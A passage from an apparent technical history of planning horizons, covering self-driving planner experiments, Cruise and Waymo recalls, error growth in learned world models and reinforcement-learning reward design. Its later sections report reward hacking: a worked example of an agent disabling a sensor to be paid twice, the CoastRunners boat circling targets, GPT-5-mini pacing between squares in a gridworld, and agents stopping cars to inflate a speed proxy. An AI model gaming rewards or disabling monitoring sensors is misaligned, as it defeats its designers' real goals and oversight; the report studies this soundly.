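Both halves of the result have plausible explanations. A car that replans every 0.1 seconds during a lane change starts from a slightly different position and angle each time, so the new path does not join smoothly onto the old one. These small kinks add up until the car swings too wide. Guo and colleagues suspect that networks trained by imitation are especially prone to this. In one of their examples, the car kept making unnecessary lane changes, while a car that replanned less often settled into its lane. The collisions are simpler to explain, since a car following a two-second-old plan is also relying on two-second-old predictions of how everyone else will move.

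Guo and colleagues got most of both benefits by separating planning from checking. Their car keeps its plan for two seconds, but a safety monitor repeats the predictions more often and triggers a new plan if it detects danger. This raised the driving score from 84.2 to 88.9 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and from 79.1 to 84.0 when they reacted to the car. The monitor resembles PLANEX, the program that checked Shakey's plans, but it also looks for problems that have not happened yet.

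Guo and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted how other drivers would respond to the car's chosen path. In one scene, a monitor that did not use the car's plan predicted a collision and cancelled a lane change. A monitor that used the plan predicted that the other driver would give way, so the lane change went ahead. With such predictions, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. These figures come from tests with replayed traffic, in which other vehicles could not give way, so they are evidence of better predictions but not of successful cooperation. In tests where other vehicles reacted to the car, the monitor that did not use the plan had a slightly higher driving score, 84.3 against 84.0.

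A third experiment lengthened the forecast and the commitment together. A large language model can take seconds to answer, which is too slow to control a car moment by moment. In *Steins; Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) therefore had GPT-5.4 mini choose from a short list of simulated futures, and a faster program reused that choice for a set time. They tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 seconds on a simulated three-lane motorway. At one second, the model took about three seconds longer to compute its choice than the choice lasted. At four seconds, the two times were equal.

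The car never crashed, but it slowed down as the forecasts grew longer. Its average speed fell gradually from 73.4 km/h with one-second forecasts to 67.1 km/h with eight-second forecasts, then sharply to 50.0 km/h with twelve-second forecasts. Qiu and Schotten attribute the slowdown to outdated forecasts, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of looking further ahead from the effect of holding on to a choice for longer, because the car did both.

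The absence of crashes is not reassuring either, because each setting had only ten drives of 20 seconds. With no crashes in ten drives, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate still extends above a quarter. Throughout the test, a separate check replaced the chosen action when the gap to the vehicle ahead or the time to a possible collision came too close to a fixed limit. Qiu and Schotten attribute the lack of crashes to these checks. A car could also pass by driving slowly, and a test that counts only collisions would not detect that it was barely moving. When the small model Llama-3.2-3B picked every action directly, the car averaged 9.5 km/h and never crashed.

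### Cruise, October 2023

Incidents on real roads are harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun the same street with a different planner setting. The US robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo attribute failures to prediction, priorities and recognition in the recall documents for their cars. In those documents, neither company names a longer planning horizon as the cause or states how far ahead its software planned, in distance or time.

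The best-documented case is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crossing on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian stepped out against her signal.

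She was in the Cruise car's lane for about 2.6 seconds. In that time the car sped up from roughly 5.5 to 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h), because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, as she left the lane more than five seconds before the car hit her. But a car that slowed down for anyone in its lane would have been travelling more slowly when the emergency began, and Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down in this situation.

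She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise software was predicting paths for both her and the Nissan, and about two seconds before the Nissan struck her, those paths were consistent with a collision. The software did not consider that possibility. It lacked a step that compared the two paths and worked out the consequences for the Cruise car's own lane. Looking further ahead would not have helped, since the predictions already contained the collision.

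The impact threw her towards the Cruise car. She entered its lane 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the software had lost continuous track of her after the first collision, and the car sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. It hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later. Its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic and park after such a collision. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five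 seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over.

The pullover shows a risk of the terminal constraints described in the previous section. Cruise's engineers had defined a safe end state in which the car was parked out of the way of traffic, but the car's model of the situation did not include the person underneath it. Staying where it had first stopped would have been safer. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably struck, the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving. This requirement would have limited how long the car acted without a human check and left the planner unchanged.

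Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, lists 950 affected vehicles. According to Cruise, a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was after the impact. The recall dealt with behaviour after a collision, so it did not change the acceleration towards the crossing. By the time the case closed in January 2025, Cruise had shut down and none of its cars were driving themselves on public roads.

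### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars could move on while waiting for a school bus. Its software has features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software could classify a waiting car as impeding the school bus, or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the way. These features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a software version dated 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do.

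Waymo does not explain in the report why the new predictions had this effect. The software may have predicted that a bus would soon pull away and treated the waiting car as an obstacle to it. The car could make this mistake without planning far ahead. It had two sensible rules, to wait for the bus and to stay out of its way, and the change to the predictions altered which one took priority. Engineers add rules like the second to keep a cautious car from blocking everyone else, so a fix for one failure of prediction-based driving helped cause another.

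The first known case came on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer put giving way to other vehicles ahead of the duty to wait. By then the cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour. Waymo reported no collisions.

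A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA returned to the matter and opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The inquiry covered nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The company may have fixed the fault it described but left others that cause the same behaviour. If so, the new predictions were only part of the explanation.

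### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The second series of Waymo recalls began with roadworks. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well its cars recognized closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered freeway lanes with work in progress. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to issue a recall.

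NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In it, Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second fault is familiar from planners that add up penalties, like the robot controller described at the start. If such a planner assigns a larger penalty to staying near a hazard than to crossing a line of cones, the path with the lowest total penalty runs between the cones.

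A longer horizon could even have helped in such a case. A plan that reached the workers and machinery farther down the closed lane would have collected more penalties, provided the software had recognised them. Where it had not recognised the construction zone at all, extra lookahead would have made no difference.

A car can also recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. In another recall, in May 2026, Waymo reported that a car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

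On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software for handling construction zones. It recognised roadworks better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a second incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite the corrective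 measures already in place, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's entire driverless fleet. One recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November. The Cruise car had also lost track of a person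 it still needed to account for. In both cases the software needed to keep track of what it had recently detected at least as much as it needed to predict further ahead.

The other recall again concerns closed freeway lanes. The June update had already addressed both recognition and priorities, but five months later cars were again driving into closed lanes. When Waymo announced the new recall on 20 November, it was still working on a remedy. It described the circumstances as unusual and reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Waymo also maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, but that claim cannot be tested against a list of recalls, which leaves out the trips on which nothing went wrong.

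## From 2015: planning inside learned world models

Engineers can write a world model for a car or a chemical plant because they know the equations, but nobody has equally good equations for a robot finger spinning a loose object, or for a video game seen only as pixels. In such cases, a neural network can learn a model from recorded experience by learning to predict the next state from the current state and action. The learned model is slightly wrong almost everywhere, and a planner that looks many steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one.

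### How small errors grow

Suppose a single prediction is never off by more than ε. Let L be the most by which the real system can stretch a difference in one step, so that two states a distance d apart end up no more than L × d apart after the same action. Write e_h for the gap between the imagined state and the real one after h steps. At the next step the old gap grows by a factor of up to L, and the model adds a new error of up to ε:

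e_{h+1} ≤ L·e_h + ε

The planner starts from a measured state, so e₀ = 0. Then e₁ is at most ε, e₂ is at most ε + Lε, and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is about 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50, so five times as many steps allow about 73 times as much error. If L is 1, the errors add up to at most 0.5 after 50 steps. If L is 0.9, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the rollout. A pole balanced on end behaves like the first case, because a small lean quickly becomes a large one, while a pendulum hanging in thick oil behaves like the last.

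The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every error is as large as possible and in the same direction. But it also assumes that the model is accurate to within ε in the states it generates, which may be unlike any in its training data.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested when real errors follow this pattern. They built artificial systems in which one setting, roughly equivalent to L, determines whether disturbances die away or grow, and trained neural networks to predict how the systems behave. In clearly stable systems, the error did not compound and soon settled at a steady level. As the setting approached 1, accuracy deteriorated quickly. Above 1, the predictions diverged too fast to plot.

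The growth of the error depended mainly on the system itself, which the designer of a planner often cannot change. Random noise made the predictions worse but did not make the error grow faster. Enlarging the state from 3 numbers to 81 had little effect as long as the system stayed equally stable. On simulated robots, no type of network was consistently the most accurate. Errors on many of the simulated tasks eventually leveled off, but Lambert and colleagues warn that by then the predictions are usually useless for control.

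### When a shorter horizon plans better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors to answer how far ahead an agent should plan when its model comes from limited data. The task sets γ_eval, which determines how the agent's performance is judged. The agent plans with its own γ, which can be smaller.

A smaller γ can help, as a small example shows. An agent can take a reward of 1 now or follow a five-step route to a reward of 4. Each step works 70% of the time, and if one fails the agent gets nothing. The agent has tried each step only twice, and by luck every try worked, so its model treats the route as certain. If it plans with γ = 0.99, the route looks worth 4 × 0.99⁵, or about 3.8, and the agent takes it. The route is really worth about 0.64, because all five steps succeed only 17% of the time. If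 the agent plans with γ = 0.7, the route looks worth only 0.67, so it takes the 1, which is the better choice even when judged at γ = 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on how much an agent can lose. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The planning loss is the gap between the best possible policy and the one the agent chooses, with both judged in the real environment at γ_eval, in the state where the gap is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

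R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(log(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the one used for evaluation, and it equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the horizons are 100 steps and 10 steps, so the term is 90 R_max. It is zero when γ equals γ_eval.

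The second term is the loss in performance from an inaccurate model. In it, n is the number of times the data include each action in each state, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The term shrinks as n grows. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so inaccuracy reduces performance far more when the agent plans far ahead.

Π_γ is the set of policies that would be best in at least one possible world with the given rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the set contains just one policy, apart from ties. Near γ = 1 it includes almost every possible policy. The more policies a planner chooses from, the more likely one of them is to look good only because of accidents in the data. This is overfitting, the same problem that occurs when a curve with too many adjustable parameters follows the noise in its data.

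One term falls as γ rises and the other grows, so the best γ usually lies in between and increases with more data. But the formula is too loose to find it. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the formula for small random environments. The formula put the best γ at 0 when n was below 50,000 and at the full γ_eval when n was above 900,000.

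Experiments showed the effect with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and judged every agent at γ_eval = 0.99. Each agent built its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Losses were lowest at intermediate discount factors and highest at the extremes. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every environment, but on average it stayed below 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with the roughly 100 steps over which the agents were judged.

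The exact figure probably generalizes poorly to other tasks. In these environments every action could lead to five of the ten states, so no reward was far away and a short horizon did little harm. In a maze, an agent that planned only three steps ahead would not find the exit.

Searching too deeply can hurt performance even when the model is correct. In a further test, Jiang and colleagues ran a version of Monte Carlo tree search with a correct simulator but a limited number of simulated runs. An intermediate search depth gave the best results at each limit, and the best depth increased as the limit rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000 runs. The likely reason, which differs from that for game-tree pathology, is that a deep search spreads a fixed number of runs over many more possibilities, so each estimate is based on less evidence.

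An agent can also choose γ from its own data. It builds a model from part of the data, plans with several values of γ, and scores each resulting policy in a second model built from the rest. In the random environments, this did almost as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

Arumugam and colleagues named the problem planner overfitting and showed that shortening the horizon is not the only way to reduce it. They left γ at its full value and made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. The planner then gave much lower values to plans that needed a precise run of lucky steps. Adding randomness worked much like lowering γ: some helped, too much hurt, and the best amount fell with more data. The agent does worse when it can choose among many policies based on little data, and a long horizon is only one of the things that widen that choice.

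### Plans that exploit the model

Compounding error would spoil even a plan picked at random, and a planner adds a second error by picking the plan with the highest score. Suppose the agent in the example has 100 separate five-step routes to choose from, each with a 70% chance of success at every step, and has tried every step twice. The chance that all ten trials succeeded is only 2.8% for any one route, but 94% for at least one of the 100, and the planner will choose a route with no recorded failures if there is one. The model's estimates of the individual steps are right on average, but its estimate for the chosen route is far too high.

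*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses a plan because the learned model overestimates how well it will work. This can happen even in a short rollout, because one badly overrated step is enough, and a more thorough search makes it worse. A longer planning horizon increases the risk mainly by giving the planner more plans to compare.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for a long time there but did badly in the real game, where the monsters fired as usual. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable, and agents trained that way did better in the real game. Arumugam and colleagues' random actions work in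 a similar way.

A low average prediction error would not rule out this kind of failure, because it covers only the states and actions in the recorded data, and the planner can search outside them.

### Keeping the planner where the model is good

One remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from real states. In a method that Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, the agent records its experience in the real environment. It then picks states from the record, imagines a few steps from each, and learns from both the real and the imagined experience. With the earlier values of ε and L, the error in one 50-step rollout can reach 11.6. Ten five-step rollouts provide the same amount of imagined experience, each with an error of at most 0.06. Lambert and colleagues point out that with short rollouts, the agent gives up much of the foresight that a world model could offer.

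A planner's horizon can vary from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to estimate how much model error would build up around each state and to plan further ahead where the estimate was lower. The agent learned considerably more efficiently than the methods they compared it with, including ones that used no model.

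Short rollouts limit how far an error can grow, but a planner can still exploit a mistake in the first few steps. Ensembles address this more directly. Engineers train several models separately and have the planner run each plan through all of them. Where data are plentiful the models should agree, and where data are scarce they tend to differ. The planner can then subtract a penalty for disagreement:

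score = average predicted reward − λ × disagreement

The constant λ sets how cautious the planner is. If λ is too large, the agent stays with what it has already tried and never finds anything better. An ensemble can improve planning without improving prediction. Lambert and colleagues found that ensembles predicted more accurately on some simulated systems but not on others.

The models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction if their shared data is misleading, as the five-step route shows. Suppose engineers train each model on a random resample of the agent's records. Every record of the lucky route is a success, so every resample contains only successes for that route. All the models then predict that the route is safe, and the penalty is zero.

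A penalty for scarce data would catch this. For example, the planner could estimate each step's chance of success as (successes + 1)/(tries + 2). Two successes in two tries would give 75% per step and make the route worth about 0.90 at γ = 0.99, so the agent would take the sure reward of 1. If each step had succeeded in all 100 tries, the route would be worth about 3.6 and the agent would follow it. A smaller discount factor cannot distinguish between these two cases, and at γ = 0.7 the agent turns down the route in both.

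### Replacing lookahead with a value estimate

Receding-horizon controllers used a hand-written V to estimate what comes after the planning window. An agent can learn V from experience instead. It plans H steps and picks the actions that maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{H−1}r_{H−1} + γ^H V(s_H)

where V(s_H) estimates all the discounted reward the agent will collect after the last imagined state. The planning horizon can be a handful of steps while the optimisation horizon, through V, is in the hundreds.

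This is how the robots in the shielding experiments described earlier found ways around obstacles without planning very far ahead. In one environment, Banerjee and colleagues compared planning horizons of one, five and nine steps. Five steps did much better than one, but nine eventually did no better than five.

The value estimate, V, is also learned from data, so it can be too high. The planner applies it at the end of the rollout, where the predicted state is least reliable. Lengthening the planning window puts less weight on V but applies it to a less accurate state.

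### How far current world models can plan

*HaM-World* (2026) illustrates this balance and combines several of these remedies. Its planner looks six steps ahead, adds a learned value estimate, carries out one action and replans. To choose an action, it tries 128 random action sequences in the model, keeps the best 16, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this six times.

*HaM-World* is meant to address a problem that the error bound does not reveal. A learned model can shrink differences between states even when the real system preserves them. Each prediction then brings the imagined states slightly closer together, until different plans seem to lead to the same state and the planner cannot tell them apart. To counteract this, *HaM-World* adds an energy-like quantity, borrowed from mechanics, to the model.

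They then varied the planning horizon without retraining the model. The scores below are total rewards, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Simulated task | Score at 6 steps | Best horizon | Score at best horizon | Score at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 steps | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Running on two legs | 184.4 | 14 steps | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
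| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 steps | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 steps | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task, and three of the four scores were lower at 20 steps than at 6. Planning 20 steps ahead also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The simulator pauses while the planner computes, so slow computation cannot explain the lower scores here, although it did explain the worse results of the car that predicted 20 seconds ahead.

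The experiment shows that this planner did worse when it looked too far ahead, but not how much of the loss came from prediction error, the obvious explanation. On the finger task, the error was 16 times as large after 20 steps as after three. The arm task had a still larger error at 20 steps but lost much less of its score, although errors on different tasks are not strictly comparable. The search also became harder, because the planner had the same number of candidate sequences at every horizon and a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to get right as a six-step plan. Training may have favoured the shorter horizon too, because the model learned from data that a six-step planner had collected. Giving the 20-step planner many more candidates would help to separate the effect of model error from that of the harder search.

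Another test in *HaM-World* measured how often the model picked the best action sequence. HaM-World and a rival model, TD-MPC2, scored the same 64 sequences in each of 600 situations, and a simulator then identified the best one. HaM-World ranked that sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2. As in the rook endgame, errors in the scores do no harm if they leave the order unchanged, but here they usually changed which sequence came first in both models.

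### When the model is not the problem

A planner may fail on distant goals for reasons other than an inaccurate model. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed descriptions of images rather than the images themselves. In a simple world of two rooms joined by a door, the agent had to reach a place shown in a goal image. With a planning horizon of 25 steps throughout, it reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

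The model's predictions stayed accurate. After 75 steps, three times the planner's longest horizon, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The problem was the planner's score, which rated a plan higher the closer the description of its last imagined state was to that of the goal image. This closeness was a good guide to real distance only at short range. It hardly changed beyond about 80 units, and beyond about 120 it increased with distance, so the agent could improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

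Singh kept the model and the planning horizon but replaced the score with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images. Success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 98%, matching the rate on the near ones. A score based on straight-line distance reached 88%. It ignored the wall between the rooms, a fault shared by the robot that got stuck at a wall at the start of this history. The learned estimate rated places on the other side of the wall as about 24% farther away than places in the same room at the same straight-line distance.

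The repair still depended on model accuracy. On another version of the model, released by LeWorldModel's original developers, the learned estimate raised success only from 14% to 34%, while straight-line distance reached 70%. That version's imagined states drifted further from real ones, and the learned estimate was unreliable on them. Singh tested one environment, with one training run per version, so the study shows that a bad score can be mistaken for a bad model, but not how often this happens.

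Singh's measurements offer an explanation for an odd result in an earlier study of the same system, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026). Of the three trained versions compared in that study, the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals. Singh found that the less accurate versions happened to have descriptions that tracked distance better. With the new score, the most accurate version became the best planner. But the versions also differed in how many past images they used, so neither study can establish whether training for accuracy caused the poor scores.

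### Do better models simply move the limit?

Much of the evidence suggests that the limit on useful lookahead is temporary and will rise as models improve. The best discount factor in Jiang and colleagues' experiments rose with the amount of data. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, extended the result to an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it has learned. As its model improves from task to task, the agent can plan further ahead, even with little data on each new task.

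How much a more accurate model extends the planning horizon depends on the system. Suppose a plan is useful until the error bound reaches 1. With L = 1.1 and an error per step of ε = 0.01, that happens after about 25 steps. Each tenfold cut in ε adds about 24 steps, extending the horizon to about 48 steps and then 72. If L is 1, the first tenfold cut extends it from 100 steps to 1,000. If L is 0.9, the bound never reaches 1, even with ε at 0.01. Better models therefore help least in unstable systems, such as a balancing robot, unless the robot also measures and replans often.

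Model exploitation may not decline in the same way, because the search usually grows too. With two possible actions per step, there are 1,024 ten-step plans and more than a million 20-step plans. Suppose the agent with the five-step routes doubles its data by trying every step four times. A planner comparing 100 routes then has an 8% chance of finding one with a misleadingly perfect record. If it compares 10,000 routes, it is almost certain to find one, even though the extra data have made each estimate more reliable.

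A model can also improve in ways that do little for planning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that a video generator may produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control, for example because it misses hidden causes or the effects of an action. It adds that the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. More recordings of normal operation would lower the average error without making the model more accurate about these events. A planner that looks further ahead has more ways of reaching them, and a high score in the imagined world does not show whether it has.

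## From 2016: agents trained over long games exploit rewards and take detours

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can act to gain distant rewards without planning for them if its discount factor is high enough for those rewards to affect its training. By 2018 researchers had lengthened the optimisation horizon of such agents from seconds to minutes.

### What a longer horizon did for OpenAI Five

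OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each network chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

Describing an earlier stage of the project, OpenAI (2018) reported raising the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run. This lengthened the half-life of rewards, the delay at which a reward counts for half its full value, from 46 seconds to five minutes. At the original setting, a reward five minutes away counted for about 1% of its full value. In two well-known earlier papers that OpenAI cited for comparison, the longest half-lives were 0.5 and 4.4 seconds.

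Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, convert the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) to game time by multiplying it by 0.133 seconds. In the run that produced the champion, the horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840, or 14 minutes. The algorithm did not need to process whole games to achieve this, because it adjusted the network using samples about two seconds long and used a learned estimate of future reward, like the V of the previous section, in place of the rest of the game.

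The longer horizon improved play. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued its training with several horizons, including the old one for comparison. Agents with longer horizons beat the original more often, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank towards the end. The last increase in the main run turned out to be unnecessary, since a second agent, trained from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded 6 minutes, won over 98% of its games against the main run's final agent.

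OpenAI Five also learned to give up quick gains. By 2018 its heroes were grouping to attack towers when they could have been collecting gold, which OpenAI took as evidence that the system was optimising over a long horizon. In the main run, the agent at first went for large fights and could not recover if it fell behind. Later it avoided fights when behind and gathered resources. But by then OpenAI had also doubled the size of the network's memory and trained it on far more games, so the discount factor may explain only part of the new style's success.

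An agent trained with an optimisation horizon of 14 minutes may plan less far ahead than that. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict from the agent's memory what it would do next, such as which tower a hero would help to destroy. They found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Their method may have missed longer plans, because it discounted events with a horizon of two minutes and so gave little weight to anything much later. It may also overstate how much the agent planned, because the agent's memory could help to predict an attack without containing a plan for one.

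Even with a horizon of many minutes, OpenAI rewarded its agents both for winning and for things that usually go with winning, such as gold and kills. It did so because, in a one-against-one version of the game, an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost learned about ten times more slowly and ended up weaker. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so that two copies of the agent could not both score well by helping each other. Proxy rewards, which stand in for the real goal, speed up training but also give an agent something to exploit.

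### When a set-up move starts to pay

Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a job, and a sensor then ends the episode. If the agent works honestly, it finishes at step 5. It can also disable the sensor first, which takes time, and then get paid for the job twice, at step 15 and again at step 20. The honest course is worth γ⁵ and the exploit γ¹⁵ + γ²⁰. Dividing both by γ⁵ shows that the exploit wins when

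γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ > 1

which is true for γ above about 0.945.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of finishing honestly | Value of disabling the sensor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.945 | 18 steps | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.95 | 1.68 |

Disabling the sensor is an instrumental detour. A later experiment in this report, in which an agent blocks a camera, has a similar structure. Engineers who raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to help an agent with long jobs would also make this detour worthwhile, even without changing the reward.

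The flaw in the reward was there all along, though. If the engineers rewarded only the first finished job, the exploit would be worth γ¹⁵, which is less than γ⁵ at every discount factor below 1. The amount of reward available also matters. If the agent could keep collecting 1 every five steps forever, the exploit would already be the better choice at a γ of about 0.908, an effective horizon of 11 steps.

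A high discount factor also doesn't ensure the agent will find the exploit. An agent that learns by trial and error has to disable the sensor by chance and then keep working long enough to receive the reward. Only then can training reinforce disabling the sensor.

### Exploits that pay quickly

In the best-known example of reward hacking, the agent did not have to wait long for its reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

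Each circle brought more points, so even an agent that valued little beyond the next few targets would have had reason to stay in the lagoon. An agent with a longer horizon that counted all future points equally would have stayed too, because circling earned more over a whole game than an agent could get by completing the course normally.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature boat race in its set of simple safety tests. In each test, an agent moves one square at a time on a small grid, and the designers keep a score, hidden from the agent, of how well it does what they want. In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track, and it gets 3 points for entering certain squares in the right direction. It can earn points at the same rate by stepping back and forth on one of those squares, so the discount factor gives it no reason to prefer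 either behaviour.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the test without explaining the goal or the rewards. In one run, GPT-5-mini began moving between two squares after step 36 and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1. The failure is more like the robot stuck at the wall than the boat in the lagoon, because it wasn't a clever exploit.

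Training on the reward did not solve such problems. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on several of the grid tasks and found that the models' visible reward rose while their hidden scores stagnated or fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before discovering a safer one. They tried too few alternatives during training, and a higher discount factor alone would not make them try more.

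### Larger networks with the same horizon

Agents can also become better at exploiting a reward while their horizon stays the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the intended reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

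With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to worse results on the true reward, and with four of those five the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, agents controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck.

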